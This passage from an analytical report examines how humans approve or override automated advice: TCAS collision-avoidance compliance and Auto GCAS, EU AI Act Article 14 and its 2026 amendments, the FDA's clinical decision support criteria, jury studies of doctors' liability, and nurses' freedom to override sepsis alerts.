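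Michalski and Drozdowski later added a more lenient method that allows for this. FlightGlobal reports that about half the pilots still failed to reach the required rate after an instruction to climb or descend, and that up to 22% moved in the opposite direction. Compliance is therefore probably higher than 38% but well below what pilots report in a voluntary survey. The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons.

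Some pilots misunderstand the advice. Older versions of TCAS told pilots who were climbing or descending too fast to "adjust vertical speed", which meant to reduce it. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus crew that responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. Newer versions say "level off".

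Pilots also get little practice. The radar study recorded 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every nine years. In the survey, pilots whose simulator training included unannounced advisories tended to respond better in real flights.

Pilots who rely on their eyes may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and at night they can't judge its altitude or path well. They also can't tell whether it is about to climb or descend, though they may be right that the two aircraft would not have collided. In November 2011, a Finnair crew kept another Boeing in sight and continued to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The other crew had begun to descend as instructed, and TCAS had to reverse its advice to them. In 84% of encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an advisory, so refusing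 it could not have upset a coordinated manoeuvre, but the pilot has no reliable way of knowing this at the time.

Despite the lesson of Überlingen, a similar conflict occurred over Switzerland in June 2011. The crew of a small business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They passed an Airbus with 50 feet of vertical separation and about 1.1 kilometres of horizontal separation. Both pilots were experienced managers at their company, and investigators found no explanation for their actions.

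Refusals can raise the risk considerably. If both crews always respond to TCAS, the simulated risk is 1/62 of the risk without it. If only one aircraft benefits from TCAS, the fraction rises to about 1/8, which is nearly eight times as high. If one of the two crews ignored TCAS in 11% of encounters, the risk would be about 74% higher than with full compliance, and higher still if some of those crews moved in the direction opposite to the one TCAS advised.

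### Autopilots and Auto GCAS

Airbus designed its A380 and A350 to fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. In the levels of automation described at the start, this is a system that carries out its proposal unless the human stops it.

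An autopilot that responds immediately saves up to five seconds, which at the standard rate adds up to 125 feet of separation for each aircraft. It also removes the risk that a pilot will misunderstand "adjust vertical speed". Airbus offers another function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. Getting fewer unnecessary advisories should give pilots less reason to distrust the next one.

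The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on American fighter jets such as the F-16, gives the machine more authority. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

A fighter pilot who has passed out in a tight turn cannot approve an action beforehand. Auto GCAS instead acts unless the pilot vetoes it, so it still works if the pilot is unconscious, and a pilot who is deliberately flying low can stop it. It waits until almost the last moment so that it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Cancelling it is also less likely to endanger anyone else than overriding TCAS, because a second aircraft may be following TCAS instructions coordinated with the first.

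### Why the same obedience would not suit most medical advice

Engineers can test collision advice far more thoroughly than treatment advice. For ACAS X, they used nine months of American radar tracks to model how aircraft behave near each other, then simulated large numbers of encounters. They also flew 279 scripted encounters and tested the system in ordinary flights for nine months. An aircraft's motion is predictable over half a minute, so a simulation can show fairly reliably what would have happened if the pilot had climbed instead of descending. Nobody can replay a patient's illness with a different dose, so the AI Clinician's developers had to rely on past records alone.

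The pilot also has little time to decide and little information that TCAS lacks. The BFU concluded that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A doctor, by contrast, can often examine the patient and learn something that the software does not know.

However, time pressure alone does not justify requiring operators to obey a warning. The Copenhagen dispatchers also had to decide quickly, but following every cardiac arrest alarm would have sent about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest they recognised. By contrast, an unnecessary TCAS manoeuvre usually takes an aircraft only a few hundred feet off its altitude for a minute or so.

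Most TCAS advisories are unnecessary in hindsight, so it matters that following one usually takes only a brief change of altitude. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours. If TCAS has reduced the risk by a factor of 62, there would be about one every 10 million hours without it. The European radar data suggest roughly 1,500 advisories in that time. By this crude estimate, only about one advisory in 1,500 prevents a collision, a far smaller share than for the sepsis alerts that nurses learn to ignore. Obeying is still worthwhile, because a collision is far more than 1,500 times as bad as a brief change of altitude. The low share also helps explain why experienced pilots refuse advisories, since refusing rarely leads to a collision.

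On these grounds, a hospital could reasonably require staff to obey an alert to check a patient, but not one to give a large dose of a vasopressor.

Coordination is even rarer in medicine, where a doctor who refuses a dose does not usually make another doctor's correct action dangerous. The closest case is the AI Clinician's linked doses of fluid and vasopressor, but the doctor controls both and can refuse the whole plan, whereas a pilot cannot cancel a maneuver the other crew has already begun.

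## What the law requires of human approval and override

International rules set out how a pilot must respond to a TCAS instruction, but doctors and dispatchers seldom have such a rule. The main European and American laws on their software regulate the product and its maker, and leave each decision to the person using it. If that person decides wrongly, the consequences for them depend on juries, employers and a few attempts to protect staff by law.

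### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most obligations in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can enter this class. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as classifying emergency calls or deciding who gets an ambulance first.

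Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do. The examples on the right come from cases described earlier.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | A nurse knows that a sepsis model misses 40% of cases |
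| Remain aware of automation bias | A radiologist knows that a wrong suggestion may sway her |
| Interpret the output correctly | A dispatcher knows that fewer than one alarm in five is true |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor orders a different dose |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A nurse stops an automatic infusion |

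Having these powers doesn't generally mean that a person must approve each action first. A system that acts unless vetoed could comply, as long as someone can stop it and its design suits the risk. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from such software until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police and border control. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's students made no fewer errors when they watched the aid in pairs.

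Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the operator to use these powers. A screen could offer every power in the table and give the operator three seconds to use them. A court might well find that such a system can't be "effectively overseen", as the article's first paragraph requires. The requirement for a safe halt is also harder to meet than it looks, as Waymo's stalled cars showed.

### Awareness of a bias that is hard to prove

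Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Article 14 may be the first provision in EU law to name one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act deals with it. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, which a company could easily read as a duty to put a warning in the manual. A warning is unlikely to be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the first ChatGPT trial.

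The duty also falls on a company that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, such as a hospital, decides how many patients each nurse has and how much training she gets, and influences how tired she is. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that a hospital must deal with the causes it controls.

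Enforcement would then require proof of bias. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose from an AI may still have decided soundly, and one case can't show whether she was biased. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions made under controlled conditions, and re-creating those conditions after an accident would be slow and expensive. A court would also need to know what the right decision was, and even experts disagree about sepsis doses.

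Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could review the instructions staff received and the time stamps on their decisions. If a nurse approved 40 proposals in two minutes, that would be good evidence that she wasn't reading them. It would be much weaker evidence that any single approval was wrong, since most of the 40 proposals were probably right.

They propose putting a "state of research" clause in the harmonised standards, the technical documents companies will use to show compliance. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to reject good advice. The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement for bias. They doubt that regulators would impose that burden on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist approved by psychologists as an alternative.

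A checklist would have to rely on limited research. For example, experiments on judging before seeing the advice have produced conflicting results, so it isn't clear whether a checklist should include that step. Testing may be cheaper than feared. A hospital could plant wrong proposals among simulated patients, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. This would avoid the problem of proof, because the hospital would know which proposals were wrong and would measure a group of staff rather than diagnose one person.

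### An incentive to encourage rejection

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names only automation bias, and so treats wrongly rejecting advice as less serious than wrongly following it. They suggest this may be a choice to favour human autonomy and accept some human error. It could lead a provider to design a system that encourages users to reject its advice, for instance by displaying doubts about every output. The provider would look compliant, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected.

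For example, suppose a constant warning leads the doctor in the earlier table of 100 cases to catch seven of the software's errors instead of six, but to reject 15 correct recommendations instead of 12. She now gets only 82 cases right instead of 84. An inspector who looked only for automation bias would still record an improvement, because the doctor gave up a right answer for wrong advice once instead of twice.

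Article 14 gives some protection against this, since overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A warning that appears whether or not the output is doubtful makes correct interpretation harder.

### Dates, exemptions and the Commission's draft view

None of these duties binds providers of high-risk systems yet. Stand-alone systems were due to comply from August 2026. An EU amendment postponing the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The later date covers AI in medical devices.

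The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards as one reason. It also softens a duty that applies to AI more widely, so that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but have to take measures to support that understanding. And it narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes software that only improves performance or convenience, which probably includes a program that reorders trains to reduce delays.

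A hospital can't be sure that Article 14 in its present form will apply to its dosing software. The amendments, as published by the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, allow the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including Article 14, where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the details. In December 2025 it had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter obligations, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

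Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026), so a provider can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a person approve every output. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises two reasons for this. A person in the loop doesn't change what the system is for or where people use it, and the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also remove a system from that category. In Liu's terms, dosing software at level A1, which only advises, could be high-risk, as could software at A3.

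According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the draft exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, and human involvement can count towards that exemption. The provider makes this assessment itself before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that one of the conditions depends on "proper human review" without a standard for what makes a review proper. If the reviewer nearly always agrees with the machine, the system may influence decisions as much as one the Act classes as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

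European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even when the lender's staff have the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

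### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review advice can take software outside device regulation altogether. Congress set four criteria in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads them in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), decision software is not a device if it meets all four:

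1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

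For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, describe the data behind it, and show which facts about the patient led to the algorithm's recommendation and which were missing. A doctor can't absorb all that while a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, so it matters how the FDA treats urgent decisions.

The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion. Software for time-critical decisions failed this criterion because the FDA considered that such software directs the professional's judgment rather than supporting it. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, because people who must act quickly don't have time to consider other information. It also thought that people accept a single answer more readily than one option in a list, so software that gave one specific answer failed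 too.

The 2026 version relaxes the rule on single answers. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The new version also drops "not intended to support time-critical decision-making" from its description of the third criterion. Law firms interpret this deletion differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* presents it as a retreat that lets clinicians use more software without device regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* says that the FDA moved the language to the fourth criterion. National Law Review notes that the old position remains in at least one place under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

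The guidance itself mostly supports the view that urgent software is still regulated. The FDA says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Of its 32 examples of software that remains a device, 11 mention time-critical decisions. One is an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke, which describes the ward alerts discussed earlier. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reaches the same conclusion.

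Some of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ partly or wholly in urgency:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | Remains a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
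| Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

In a later passage, however, the FDA lists time pressure and the level of automation as things it "considers" when applying the fourth criterion, which sounds more like weighing factors than a flat exclusion. The FDA also never defines "time-critical" in minutes or hours, but its examples suggest a broad reading, since they include software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need hospitalization.

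Moving the exclusion probably makes it easier to defend legally. In 2022 the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson complained that the time-critical test went beyond what Congress had written (BioWorld, *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The statute doesn't mention urgency, but it requires that a professional be able to review the advice independently, which seems hard to do in a few seconds.

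The approach is weaker in its assumptions about decisions that aren't urgent. People need time to review advice if they are to catch a mistake, but the first ChatGPT trial suggests that time alone isn't enough. The experiment with American radiologists showed that a list isn't always safer than a single answer.

The criteria give developers a reason to explain their software's advice, which is useful. But because the criteria depend on a product's intended use, developers also have a reason to describe it as unsuitable for emergencies, even though a doctor may still use it in one.

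### How jurors judge doctors

A doctor who harms a patient after using AI software may have to defend her decision to a jury. American courts generally ask whether she acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. They have decided few cases about AI advice, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge her similarly favourably for rejecting it and giving standard care. A doctor worried about being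 sued would therefore have a clear reason to accept standard advice, but less reason than one might expect to reject unusual advice.

People are more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a diagnosis if an AI had flagged it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, about 50% did, which was not clearly different from the case without AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed most or all of the extra blame.

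Participants in both experiments read short summaries, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. Like real jurors, they knew that the patient had been harmed. Real jurors rarely see cases in which a doctor ignored a false alarm and spared the patient a needless scan.

This can change what a doctor does before anything goes wrong. Suppose an alert proposes a further test with a benefit of 4 if the alert is true and a harm of 1 if it is false. The test is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 20% chance of being true. If the doctor also fears a lawsuit for ignoring a true alert, and gives that fear a weight of 15, her personal threshold falls to 1/(4 + 15 + 1), or 5%. She will order tests for alerts with a 5% to 20% chance of being true, even though they do patients more harm than good on average. A hospital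 can reduce this distortion by recording how often its alerts are false, because that information made participants more lenient.

### Nurses who must obey an alert

Nurses may worry more immediately about workplace discipline than about a lawsuit. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules called for a blood test. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

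A hospital may reasonably decide that nurses should test for sepsis even when they doubt an alert, because a blood test does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill. But under this rule, a nurse risks her job by rejecting a true alert and risks nothing by following a false one. If she considers only her own interests, she should follow every alert, however unlikely it is to be true. The hospital then pays for her judgment without benefiting from it, and its records will show near-perfect compliance whether or not the alerts are good.

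The same article reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, an American union. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of these, 17% said they were free to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not allowed to, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue and the survey relies on the nurses' own judgment, so it doesn't show how often they were right. It suggests that many of them lack the power to override that Article 14 assumes they have.

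### Laws that protect an override

Unions have backed bills to give nurses that power. AB 858, introduced in California in 2021, would have allowed hospital staff who provide direct patient care to override health software and clinical guidelines when their professional judgment and the limits of their role allowed it. It would also have barred employers from retaliating against them.

The European rules address override through requirements on the product. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override a system, but doesn't forbid her employer from punishing her for doing so. Article 26 may help because it requires that overseers have "authority", which a nurse arguably lacks if she faces discipline whenever she overrides wrongly. The FDA's guidance concerns software and its makers, so it doesn't protect her from her employer.

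A ban on retaliation removes the reason to follow every alert, but a ban that covered any override would also protect a nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at the patient. Limiting it to overrides based on professional judgment avoids this, as long as someone can tell afterwards that the nurse used her judgment. A short note such as "leukaemia explains the blood count" would be enough, and would take little longer than accepting the alert.

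A patient could still sue a nurse whose employer can't punish her for a mistaken override, and the alert would be evidence against her. But giving full immunity only to overrides would make rejecting advice the safe choice for her, whatever the patient needed. Courts and employers would distort her decision least if they judged both acceptance and rejection by whether the choice was reasonable given what she knew and how much time she had.
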